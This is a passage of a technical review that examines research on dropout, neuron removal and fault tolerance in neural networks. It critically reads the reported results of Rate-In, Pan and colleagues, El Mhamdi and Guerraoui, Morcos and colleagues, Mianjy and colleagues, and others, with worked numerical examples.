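The resulting rates stay fixed for the 30 Monte Carlo passes on that input. Information here means the mutual information between the input and the layer's activations, rather than between the label and the weights.

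The classification tests added dropout to existing networks for medical images, so this was injected dropout. Zeevi and colleagues set ε equal to the dropout rate of the competing methods. The table gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the average accuracy as the most uncertain predictions are progressively discarded:

| Images and accuracy with dropout off | Method | Rate or ε = 0.05 | Rate or ε = 0.10 | Rate or ε = 0.20 |
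|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cells, 0.68 | Rate-In | 0.68 (0.84) | 0.64 (0.80) | 0.48 (0.59) |
| | Constant rate | 0.53 (0.67) | 0.31 (0.37) | 0.09 (0.25) |
| Colon tissue, 0.90 | Rate-In | 0.90 (0.98) | 0.88 (0.97) | 0.75 (0.91) |
| | Constant rate | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.75 (0.91) | 0.41 (0.56) |
| Blood cells, 0.97 | Rate-In | 0.96 (0.99) | 0.93 (0.99) | 0.82 (0.92) |
| | Constant rate | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.58 (0.75) |

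Rate-In does better in nearly every comparison, but its ε of 0.20 means losing 20 percent of the information, which is not the same as dropping 20 percent of the units. On the colon images, Rate-In with ε = 0.20 has the same two scores as a constant rate of 0.10. Some of its advantage may therefore come from using less dropout overall rather than distributing it better. The classification tests didn't include constant rates below 0.05, which might have preserved accuracy equally well. The paper also doesn't report how well the network's ordinary confidence, with dropout off, would have identified the predictions to discard.

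The segmentation tests, in which a network outlines organs and tumours in scans, did include a constant rate of 0.01. In the inner region of the prostate, at a setting of 0.10, the calibration error was 0.0049 with Rate-In and 0.0107 with a constant rate. When each method used its best setting, the errors were 0.0040 and 0.0043. Across the four regions tested, Rate-In's best calibration error was 1 to 7 percent lower than the constant rate's. Rate-In's main benefit here is that a poorly chosen setting increases the error less.

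Rate-In also concentrated uncertainty more strongly along the edges of the prostate regions, even when each method used its best setting. This seems sensible because radiologists find those edges ambiguous, but the score measures only where the uncertainty lies, not whether the network makes its errors there.

On simulated regression data, Zeevi and colleagues divided the width of the intervals by their coverage and treated lower ratios as better. This measure can favor intervals that are too narrow. An interval of width 1 with 95 percent coverage scores 1.05, while an interval of width 0.5 with 60 percent coverage scores 0.83. Rate-In's lower ratios therefore don't establish that its intervals were more reliable.

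The search for rates averaged 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per image in the classification tests and 10 to 36 seconds per scan in the segmentation tests, with a worst case of 96 seconds. Sometimes the early layers lost so much information that a later layer could not meet the target even at a rate of zero. Zeevi and colleagues suggest keeping the loss below 10 percent, but say users may need to test the threshold. The search doesn't use labels, but checking whether the resulting rates produce calibrated uncertainty requires labelled data.

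## What happens to a trained network as more of its neurons are removed?

A dropout rate that hardly affects one network can ruin another, as happened with the crowd-counting networks. To measure how tolerance to dropout depends on training, Pan and colleagues trained digit classifiers at a range of dropout rates, evaluated each at a range of other rates, and repeated the experiment with different amounts of training data.

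### Two dropout rates varied separately

Pan and colleagues used the networks described earlier, with up to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units, and trained them on sets of 10,000 to 60,000 MNIST images. They used a tenth of each set to decide when to stop training, and applied no weight decay. For each combination of settings, they averaged over 20 training runs and 100 evaluation passes per trained network, with new masks on all the hidden layers for each pass.

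They dropped whole units instead of single connections because removing enough random connections eventually cuts every path from input to output, and the network then fails for a trivial reason. Dropping units can also cut every path at extreme rates. With 50 units per layer, a dropout rate of 0.9 removes every unit in a given layer in about 0.5 percent of passes, and a rate of 0.95 does so in about 8 percent.

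A power law summarises how the test loss depends on the number of training images N:

$$\text{loss} \propto N^{\alpha} .$$

If α is −0.5, six times as much data divides the loss by about 2.4. If α is +0.5, the same increase multiplies the loss by 2.4. Pan and colleagues use the sign of α to define three regimes, with names borrowed from clinical neuroscience:

- **α below zero (eumentia):** more training data lower the loss, as they normally do.
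- **α above zero (dementia):** the network has learned the task, but with so many units missing at evaluation, more training data raise the loss.
- **α near zero (amentia):** there was so much dropout in training that the network never learned, and the amount of data makes no difference.

At an evaluation dropout rate of 0.7, for example, more data raised the loss when the training dropout rate was below about 0.25 and lowered it when the training rate was between about 0.25 and 0.7. At training rates above about 0.7, the loss was almost constant. All three regimes appeared at every width and depth tested, although their boundaries moved.

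The critical evaluation rate is the rate at which more data stop lowering the loss and start raising it. The last column of the table gives the noise factor from the variance formula, √(p/(1 − p)), at that rate:

| Training rate | Critical evaluation rate | Share of units left | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 27% | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 23% | 1.8 |
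| 0.4 | 0.81 ± 0.04 | 19% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 17% | 2.2 |

Networks trained with more dropout had higher critical rates, which were always well above the training rate. The critical rate rose most when the training rate increased from 0.1 to 0.2. Raising the training rate from 0.1 to 0.5 tripled the noise factor during training but multiplied the critical noise factor by only 1.8.

A critical rate of 0.60 means that extra data stop helping once 60 percent of the network's units are removed. A network can lose a lot of accuracy before that point, so the rate doesn't mean that the network works normally with that many units missing.

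### Is the failure a phase transition?

Pan and colleagues argue that the network's failure as more neurons are removed is a phase transition with a definite critical point, more like ice melting at one temperature than butter softening over a range.

In physics, a transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system, the measured quantity changes gradually, but the change gets steeper as the system grows, and the curves for different system sizes cross near the critical point. Here the number of training images corresponds to the system size. At a training dropout rate of 0.1, the loss curves for different numbers of training images cross at an evaluation dropout rate of about 0.6.

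A crossing alone is weak evidence. If more data lower the loss at low evaluation rates and raise it at high ones, there must be some rate in between where they do neither. Evidence for a phase transition requires the curves to cross at the same rate for every dataset size and to steepen in a regular way. It should then be possible to stretch the horizontal axis by a factor that depends on N so that all the curves fall on one. Pan and colleagues tried two ways of stretching it:

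$$x_{\log} = (p - p_c)\,(\log N)^{1/\sigma}, \qquad x_{\text{power}} = (p - p_c)\,N^{1/\nu},$$

where p is the evaluation rate, p_c its critical value, and σ and ν are constants fitted to the data. The power form describes conventional continuous transitions. The logarithmic form describes the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition, which occurs in some two-dimensional magnets. Pan and colleagues favour the logarithmic form because the loss falls with N as a power law, which reminds them of the slow decay of order in such magnets. The standard theory of these magnets has σ = 0.5, but the fitted values are higher:

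| Training rate | Fitted σ | Misfit, logarithmic form | Fitted ν | Misfit, power form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 26.6 | 8.1 | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 115 | 11 | 114 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 184 | 9 | 185 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 106 | 10 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 188 | 8 | 181 |

The logarithmic form fits slightly better than the power form at two training rates, slightly worse at two and equally well at one. Its average misfit is 123.9, compared with 122.7 for the power form, so the table doesn't support Pan and colleagues' statement that the logarithmic form fits better on average.

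The fits are so similar because the data cover less than a factor of ten in N. Between 10,000 and 60,000 images, the logarithmic form with σ = 0.8 stretches the axis by a factor of 1.249, and the power form with ν = 8.1 by 1.248. The two forms are almost the same over this range if ν is about 10.1 times σ, because log N is about 10.1 in the middle of the range. All five pairs of fitted values match this ratio to within rounding. The large values of ν therefore follow from the values of σ and add no evidence for the logarithmic form, although Pan and colleagues take them as further support. Even if the range extended to 6 million images, the two factors would be only 1.9 and 2.2.

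Both forms also fit the data poorly. The misfit is the average squared distance of the points from a common curve, with distance measured in standard errors, so a good fit gives a value close to 1. A misfit of 26.6 puts a typical point about five standard errors from the curve, and 188 puts it nearly 14 away. Part of the misfit may come from the method, which compares each point with a straight line between its neighbours although the true curve bends. Pan and colleagues attribute the worse fits at higher training rates to the critical rate approaching 1, which leaves little room for data above it.

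Accuracy doesn't show a clear crossing. At a training dropout rate of 0.1, it falls from near 1 to 0.1, but too gradually to locate a critical point. Pan and colleagues also examined how accuracy varies around its average. At high evaluation dropout rates, the variation approaches a normal distribution, which they interpret as a sign that the units no longer interact effectively. A simpler explanation is the central limit theorem, since accuracy is an average over 10,000 images.

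There is good evidence that the data change from helpful to harmful, since the change appears at five training rates and in networks of several sizes, but the evidence that it is a phase transition is much weaker. By contrast, *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) derives five phases mathematically instead of fitting them to data. The phases depend on the relative sizes of the dropout rate, the learning rate and the width. But they describe how very wide networks with one hidden layer behave during training, so they don't predict what happens when a trained network loses neurons.

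### How much of the rising loss comes from rescaling?

It seems odd that training on more examples should make a network worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that dropout disrupts the network. The rescaling could also explain the result, because it can give wrong answers very high confidence, but they don't test this.

At an evaluation rate of 0.9, inverted rescaling multiplies each surviving activation by ten. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so if we ignore the biases, rescaling in five hidden layers multiplies all the logits by 10⁵ compared with the same mask without rescaling. This doesn't change which logit is largest, so accuracy would be the same either way. But the loss can go far higher with rescaling. Without it, the logits would shrink towards zero and the loss would settle near 2.30, as in blind guessing.

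More training data could make this worse by increasing the logits. Suppose there are two classes, and the noisy margin is +3 in half the passes and −3 in the other half. The average loss is then 1.55. If more data doubles the logits, the margins become +6 and −6 and the loss rises to 3.00, although accuracy stays at 50 percent. The published accuracies fit this explanation. Pan and colleagues report that accuracy hardly changes with the amount of data in the regime where more data increases the loss.

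Rescaling therefore probably accounts for much of the rise in loss, but the experiment always used it, so we can't tell how much. One could check this by applying temperature scaling separately for each evaluation rate and dataset size, then computing the loss again. If the loss no longer rose with more data, the extra data would have made the network overconfident but no worse at recognising digits when units are missing.

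### Why wider networks tolerate more

If n units contribute equally to an output y, the variance formula gives p/(1 − p) · y²/n. On average, M = (1 − p)n units remain, so the variance is also

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{p\,y^2}{M} .$$

For a given output, the spread depends mainly on how many units remain and only weakly on the share removed. Dropping half of 200 units and dropping 90 percent of 1,000 both leave 100. For an output of 1, the standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.09.

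Shevchenko and Mondelli (2020), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for trained networks. Their network has one hidden layer of N units, and its output is the average of the units' contributions. After training, they remove all but M units and rescale the rest so that the output is again an average. With high probability, the change in loss is at most of the order of

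$$\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \sqrt{s\,(D + \log N)},$$

where s is the step size used in training and D is the number of weights leading into each unit. The term with s becomes negligible if the steps are small enough. What remains depends on the number of units left and not on the original width. Going from 100 remaining units to 10,000 makes it about seven times smaller.

In a very wide network trained with small steps, the units behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, so the average over a few hundred is close to the average over all of them. For a similar reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The choice of removed units must be independent of the training, so this reasoning applies to random dropout but not to deliberately removing the most important units.

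An engineer can't use the theorem to calculate how many units a particular network can lose, because the bound also contains an unknown constant that grows exponentially with training time. The theorem assumes that training uses each example only once and minimises the squared error. For deeper networks, Shevchenko and Mondelli also keep the weights of the first and last layers fixed, and the number of remaining units must be much larger than the number of inputs. A network that takes MNIST images has 784 inputs, so a layer of 200 units is too narrow for the deeper-network version even before any units are removed.

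Their experiments relax some of these conditions by training all the layers and using cross-entropy loss. They removed half the units from each hidden layer and rescaled the rest. With 3,200 units per layer, the error on MNIST rose from under 2 percent to about 3 percent. On CIFAR-10, where the inputs were features from an already trained image network, it rose from under 14 percent to under 16 percent. With 12,800 units per layer, the increases were:

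| Task | Hidden layers | Increase in error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 3.6 |

The damage shrank quickly with width in every case. On CIFAR-10 it was larger with more hidden layers, as expected if each layer adds its own noise. These networks are at least 16 times as wide as those of Pan and colleagues. The experiment tested only one share of missing units, so it doesn't show how the error grows when more than half are missing. Width was also not the only thing that changed, because the wider networks trained for more passes through the data with smaller steps, as the theory requires.

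Width helps only if the network spreads its work across the additional units, since idle units do nothing to reduce the variance.

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, derive an approximation that extends the variance formula to any hidden layer whose units each fail with a small probability p:

$$\operatorname{Var} \approx p \sum_i \left(h_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\right)^2 ,$$

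where hᵢ is the activation of unit i, and the derivative measures how strongly the output y responds to it. The product of the two estimates how much the output would change if that unit failed, as cᵢ did for a single sum. We can calculate it for every unit at about the cost of one ordinary pass, with no need to draw any masks.

The approximation assumes that failures are rare, with p at most about 0.001, so it is of little use for dropout rates of 0.5 or more. It also assumes that neighbouring units compute similar things and that the network is smooth, which a ReLU network is not. Under these assumptions, the variance falls as 1/n for a layer of n units. Each layer adds to the variance, so a single narrow layer can make an otherwise wide network fragile. El-Mhamdi and colleagues confirmed the 1/n decline on MNIST, but their training included extra penalties that encouraged neighbouring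 units to be similar. They also compared three large image networks at a failure rate of 0.01 and found that the wider ones tolerated failures better, although that test used a single image.

### How many failures can a network survive?

Fault-tolerance researchers study how many units can fail before the output error exceeds a given limit. This matters for hardware in which each neuron is a separate physical component. A failed component sends zero, and nothing rescales the others.

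El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, start from the observation that a network with no more units than its task requires can't afford to lose any. Any tolerance comes from spare capacity, which they measure by accuracy. If the network's error is at most ε′ and the user can accept ε, the failures may add up to ε − ε′. With one hidden layer and activations between 0 and 1, losing a unit changes the output by at most the size of its outgoing weight. The network can therefore lose any

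$$f \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_{\max}}$$

units, where w_max is the largest outgoing weight. They show that this bound is tight by considering an adversary who removes the units with the largest weights on an input that fully activates them.

Random failures usually do less damage. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, replace the largest weight with the average size of the weights, w_av:

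$$f \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{C\,w_{\text{av}}},$$

where C is the largest activation a unit can have. Suppose the error may grow by 0.1, the activations are at most 1, the average weight is 0.01 and the largest is 0.05. The network can then lose any two units in the worst case, and ten random units on average. The bound adds up the sizes of the lost contributions without allowing positive and negative ones to cancel, so the real tolerance is often higher.

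For deeper networks, the bound on the output error starts with the error in the layer where units fail. Each later layer multiplies this by the number of working units, their average weight and K, the steepest slope of the activation function. K is 1 for a ReLU, so with 50 working units per layer and an average weight of 0.1, the bound grows fivefold per layer, or 125-fold over three layers. In practice, many of these errors cancel or reach inactive units.

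The bound for several layers can also be too low, because it multiplies the average weights of successive layers. If the same units have large incoming and large outgoing weights, the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages. Suppose a unit with activation 1 feeds two ReLU units with weights of 2 and 0, and these feed the output with weights of 2 and 0. Both average weights are 1, so the formula gives an error of at most 2 if the first unit fails, but the output falls from 4 to 0. The bound is therefore better used as an estimate than as a guarantee.

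### What dropout in training adds

To test their bound, El Mhamdi and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer of 48 ReLU units at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They removed every combination of up to five units and ran all 60,000 training images through each resulting network. The roughly 10¹¹ passes took two months.

The measured errors stayed below the bound, and networks trained with more dropout had smaller errors that were further below it. With an output error limit of 0.15, the three networks trained with dropout could lose three units, but the one trained without it could not. With a limit of 0.03, only the networks trained at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.3 could lose a unit. The experiment removed at most about 10 percent of the units, so it covers only the beginning of a degradation curve.

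El-Mhamdi and colleagues later tested whether their variance approximation could be used to rank networks by how much dropout they had been trained with. They trained MNIST networks of about 100 units at ten dropout rates between 0 and 0.06, then evaluated them at a rate of 0.05. Ranking by the approximation put only 3.6 percent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 39.9 percent for ranking by test accuracy with no units missing, which is not much better than chance. Two networks can therefore look equally accurate with all their units on but differ in how well they tolerate missing ones.

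A likely reason is that dropout training penalizes variance across masks, although this penalty may disappear in very wide networks. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* finds that the penalty persists only if the learning rate is proportional to 1/width, which makes training too slow to be practical. With larger learning rates, dropout has the same effect as randomly skipping some of the weight updates.

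Tolerance to removed neurons can also change during training while the data and architecture stay the same. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) trained a network with 256 hidden units to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. They trained it on half of all possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network first memorised the training pairs and only much later began to answer the test pairs correctly, a delay known as grokking.

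At several points in training, researchers held the weights fixed and measured test accuracy at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. After 1,000 passes through the data, test accuracy had begun to rise, but even a little dropout reduced it. After about 1,500 passes, rates below 0.2 had hardly any effect, and accuracy didn't fall substantially until the rate reached 0.5. The margins on the test pairs were probably small when the network was just starting to get them right, so a little noise was enough to change its answers.

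### A proposed threshold of 15 to 20 percent

Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, state as a theorem that a network trained at a dropout rate of 0.5 can lose about 15 to 20 percent of the neurons in a layer "with acceptable accuracy degradation". Their NeuroComp project runs each neuron on its own microcontroller.

They never define how much degradation is acceptable, so the threshold has no exact meaning. They also don't prove that it holds. They argue that the network's configuration resembles those used in training when fewer than 15 to 20 percent of neurons are missing, but not when more are. But at a training dropout rate of 0.5, about half the neurons are off in a typical training pass. In a network with 20 hidden neurons, four or fewer are off in only about 0.6 percent of passes. If similarity to the training configurations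 determined how well the network tolerates missing neurons, it should perform best with half of them missing.

The evidence comes from a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on artificial regression data. The table shows how much the mean squared error rose as neurons failed:

| Hidden neurons lost, of 20 | Share lost | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.9% |
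| 3 | 15% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 20% | 30.3% |
| 5 | 25% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 30% | 88.0% |
| 7 | 35% | 180.3% |

The error rises faster with each additional neuron lost, with no break at 15 or 20 percent. A user who can accept a 10 percent increase in error would set the threshold at two lost neurons, and one who can accept 50 percent would set it at five. The paper's conclusion gives an increase of 10 to 30 percent for four to seven lost neurons, but its table shows 30 to 180 percent.

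With all neurons working, a network trained without dropout was slightly more accurate than the one trained with it, with an error of 0.0128 compared with 0.0142. After losing three neurons, its error rose by 144 percent, compared with 18 percent for the network trained with dropout. After losing five, the increases were 437 percent without dropout and 49 percent with it. This agrees with the MNIST experiments, although it involves only 20 neurons and one artificial task.

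The NeuroComp threshold is much lower than the critical evaluation rate of 0.83 that Pan and colleagues found at the same training rate, but the two don't conflict because they measure different things. The critical rate is the rate at which more training data stop lowering the loss, in wider networks that rescale the surviving activations. Senysh and Bychkov set a limit on the error itself and don't rescale. If a quarter of the neurons in each hidden layer fail and nothing compensates, each layer passes on about 75 percent of its usual signal, so about 56 percent remains after two layers. Some of the measured error may therefore come from the output being too small, which rescaling the surviving neurons could correct.

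## What do degradation curves say about reliance on individual units?

A network relies on a unit to the extent that removing the unit worsens the network's performance. Removing units one at a time measures this directly but misses redundancy. If two units do the same job, removing either one does no harm while the other remains. A degradation curve can reveal this redundancy because it tracks performance as more and more units are removed together.

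### How to read the shape of a curve

Suppose a network classifies an image correctly only when five particular units are all present. If each unit is missing with probability p, all five survive with probability (1 − p)⁵. If any one of the five is enough, the network fails only when all five are missing, so it is right with probability 1 − p⁵. The table compares these cases with an image that depends on a single unit:

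| Share of units removed | One unit needed | All of five needed | Any one of five enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Area under the curve | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The area under the curve is the accuracy averaged over all shares of removed units from 0 to 1. For k units, it is 1/(k + 1) if all of them are necessary and k/(k + 1) if any one is enough.

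A steep early fall suggests that the answers depend on particular units that no others can replace, while a long plateau suggests redundancy. The curve is steepest when many units are each indispensable. If the network relies on a single unit, randomly removing a fraction p of the units removes that one in only a fraction p of the trials. Average performance then falls in a straight line as p grows, even though each trial either succeeds fully or fails completely.

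A plateau in a degradation curve may come from idle units rather than from units that duplicate each other's function. If a unit's activation is zero on nearly every input, removing it rarely changes the network's output.

### Networks that memorise

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used degradation curves to compare networks that had learned a general rule with networks that had memorised their training data. They set the activations of a trained network's units to zero one after another in random order, a procedure called cumulative ablation, and measured accuracy as the share of removed units grew. They repeated this with ten random orders and did not rescale the remaining activations.

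They tested a fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They removed units from every hidden layer of the MNIST network, and whole feature maps from only the last three layers of the other two.

Morcos and colleagues forced networks to memorise by shuffling some or all of the training labels among the images. A shuffled label has no connection with what its image shows, so a network can get it right only by memorising it. They measured accuracy on the training set because nobody can predict shuffled labels for new images. All the networks started close to 100 percent and fell to chance level once every unit was removed.

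Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner as units were removed than those trained on true labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels didn't always mean an earlier loss. Morcos and colleagues explain this by the amount of information each network has to store. A rule that covers thousands of images takes less capacity than thousands of separate answers, so a memorising network uses more of its units, and random removal is more likely to affect one it depends on.

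A second experiment complicates this explanation. Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all the units, scaled to each unit's variance, instead of removing any. The memorising networks again failed sooner. They treat the noise as a test of reliance on random combinations of units, but the result would also follow if memorising networks had smaller margins, because any disturbance would then change their answers sooner, however evenly they relied on their units. The curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

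Shuffled labels are also an extreme case, because the network can fit them only by memorising. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the unmodified CIFAR-10 data. The networks differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training examples and the learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps. The five networks that did best on new images tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst.

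The 200 networks fell into two groups, one with a large area under the curve and one with a small area. Morcos and colleagues suggest that training may have found two types of solution. They report that networks with a larger area also tended to generalise better within a group, which matters because a comparison between two groups would be weak evidence for a general relationship.

### The area under the curve as a predictor

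If networks that tolerate ablation better also perform better on new data, a developer could use ablation to choose between networks without setting aside test examples. Morcos and colleagues tested this on 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples in each training step). The rank correlation between the area under the degradation curve and test accuracy was 0.914, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones.

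They then drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random, many times over, and each time picked the one with the largest area:

| The picked combination was | Picked by area | Picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| The best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| Among the best five | 83% | 10% |
| Among the best ten | 98% | 21% |

On average, the picked combination was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the best one. Choosing settings by the area therefore usually avoids bad ones but seldom finds the best.

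The area also signaled when to stop training. In an MNIST network, it began to fall just as the training and test losses started to diverge, which is when overfitting sets in. During the training of a CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between the area and the test loss was −0.728.

These are small image datasets, and the 192 networks differed in only two settings. Morcos and colleagues call the experiments a proof of principle and leave open whether the method works on more complicated data.

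### Does dropout protect a network beyond its training rate?

Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout training may reduce reliance on individual units only up to the dropout rate used in training. A memorising network can survive dropout by copying each stored piece of information to several units, but it gains little from making more copies than the training rate requires. When the evaluation rate exceeds the training rate, dropout starts to remove every copy of some pieces of information.

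To put numbers on this, suppose that recalling one memorised label takes ten pieces of information, each stored in c units, and that one surviving copy of each piece is enough. The network then recalls the label with probability (1 − pᶜ)¹⁰:

| Evaluation rate | Two copies | Four copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 6% |

The network needs two copies at a training dropout rate of 0.1, and four at 0.3, to recall about nine labels in ten during training. In both cases, recall gets much worse soon after the evaluation dropout rate passes the training rate. The decline is gradual because random removal sometimes leaves a copy intact.

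Morcos and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST networks trained at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with either true or completely shuffled labels. All the networks lost little training accuracy until the share of neurons removed reached the dropout rate used in training. Past that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, as expected from the argument. The networks trained on true labels stayed accurate for much longer, and those trained at 0.3 were about as robust as those trained at 0.1.

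Morcos and colleagues conclude that dropout doesn't prevent over-reliance on individual units once the fraction of units removed exceeds the dropout rate used in training. Their evidence supports this for memorised labels. With true labels, the networks kept working when the fraction removed was well above that rate, but this comparison included no network trained without dropout, so we can't tell how much dropout contributed.

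Pan and colleagues also trained on true labels, and their critical evaluation rates, beyond which more data stop helping, were far above the training rates. But they measured test cross-entropy and rescaled the surviving activations, whereas Morcos and colleagues measured training accuracy and did not rescale.

The results also differ on the effect of the training dropout rate. Pan and colleagues' critical rate rose with the training rate, whereas Morcos and colleagues saw little difference between training rates of 0.1 and 0.3 on true labels. Accuracy may be too coarse to show the difference. Width could also explain the discrepancy, since Morcos and colleagues' networks had up to 2,048 units in a layer and Pan and colleagues' had at most 200. A very wide network may have plenty of redundancy even with light dropout.

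### Why dropout training spreads the work

For a simple kind of network, we can calculate exactly how dropout changes the division of work between units. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, studied a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. Let vᵢ be the list of weights leading into hidden unit i, and uᵢ the list of weights leading out of it. Put these lists side by side as the columns of two matrices, V and U. The network multiplies its input by UVᵀ, and the correct outputs come from multiplying the input by some matrix M. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, the expected squared error under dropout is

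$$\|M - UV^{\top}\|^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \|u_i\|^2\,\|v_i\|^2 ,$$

where r is the number of hidden units and the double bars stand for the root of the sum of squares.

The first term is the error with dropout off. The second is the variance across masks, found by averaging the variance formula for a single sum over the inputs and adding up the results over the outputs. Unit i's squared contribution, averaged and summed in the same way, is ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖². Minimising the expected error therefore also means reducing this variance.

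Write aᵢ for the product ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖, which measures how much unit i contributes. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when all the units contribute equally:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i\Big)^2 .$$

Mianjy and colleagues prove that any function such a network can compute can also be computed with all the aᵢ equal, and that the aᵢ are equal in every network with the lowest possible expected error.

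Suppose a network has one input, two hidden units and one output, and the correct output is twice the input. Each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are equal, and the dropout rate is 0.5. If only one unit contributes, the lowest expected error is 2, reached when the output equals the input. If both contribute, the lowest expected error is 1.33, reached when each unit contributes two-thirds of the input and the output is 1.33 times the input. Dropout therefore favors sharing the computation between units, but it also keeps the output below the correct value because larger weights would add too much variance.

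In larger networks, this shrinking can remove the weakest patterns in the data. The best network then combines its inputs in fewer independent ways and spreads what remains equally across all its units.

Mianjy and colleagues trained linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, at dropout rates of about 0.09, 0.33 and 0.5. The hidden units' contributions quickly became equal in every case, and did so faster at higher dropout rates. For networks whose incoming and outgoing weights are the same, they prove that even the smallest dropout rate makes all the contributions equal at every local minimum (a solution that small changes to the weights can't improve).

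This seems to contradict the argument that a network makes only as many copies as the training rate requires, because the linear network keeps spreading its work until every unit has an equal share, even at a rate of 0.09. The linear network can do this without changing its function. A network that memorises thousands of shuffled labels has few spare units, so each additional copy leaves less room for other labels. This difference probably accounts for the discrepancy, and it would also explain why networks trained on true labels stayed robust beyond their training rate.

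The proof doesn't cover most commonly used networks. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the result to some problems with deeper linear networks but leaves nonlinear activation functions as an open question. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) finds that in deep ReLU networks, the penalty from dropout behaves differently in several ways from standard penalties on large weights. A ReLU unit may also be active for only a few inputs, so even if all units had equal weights, removing one could matter a great deal for some inputs and not at all for others.

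### Do selective units matter more?

Some units respond mainly to one class of image. Researchers have often studied such units because it is easy to describe what they detect. Morcos and colleagues asked whether the network also depends on them more than on other units. They measured class selectivity with the index

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}} ,$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

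A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in test loss after its removal was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. The ImageNet network didn't depend more on selective units than on less selective ones either.

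Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, which standardises each unit's values over a batch of training examples, made networks more tolerant of ablation and their units less selective. They suggest that highly selective units may even harm performance, and that studying a network through them may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but looked at each class separately. They used two convolutional architectures, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 scene types. They removed one feature map at a time and measured accuracy on images not used in training.

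Removing a unit that responded to beds from a Places network lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, though no single removal in that layer lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

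The largest of 365 differences will often be large by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random combinations of units instead of single ones. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than it did when they removed single units, so the damage from removing single units isn't just a result of picking the largest difference.

This damage barely shows in the average because each class makes up such a small part of it. Suppose there are 365 equally common classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 20 points and leaves the others unchanged, average accuracy falls by 0.05 points. If removing another unit lowers accuracy on every class by 0.2 points, the average falls by 0.2. The second unit is nearly four times as important by the average, although no class depends on it much. Selective units can therefore matter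 greatly for their own classes and still matter less than other units overall. Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same network, confirming the result of Morcos and colleagues for overall accuracy.

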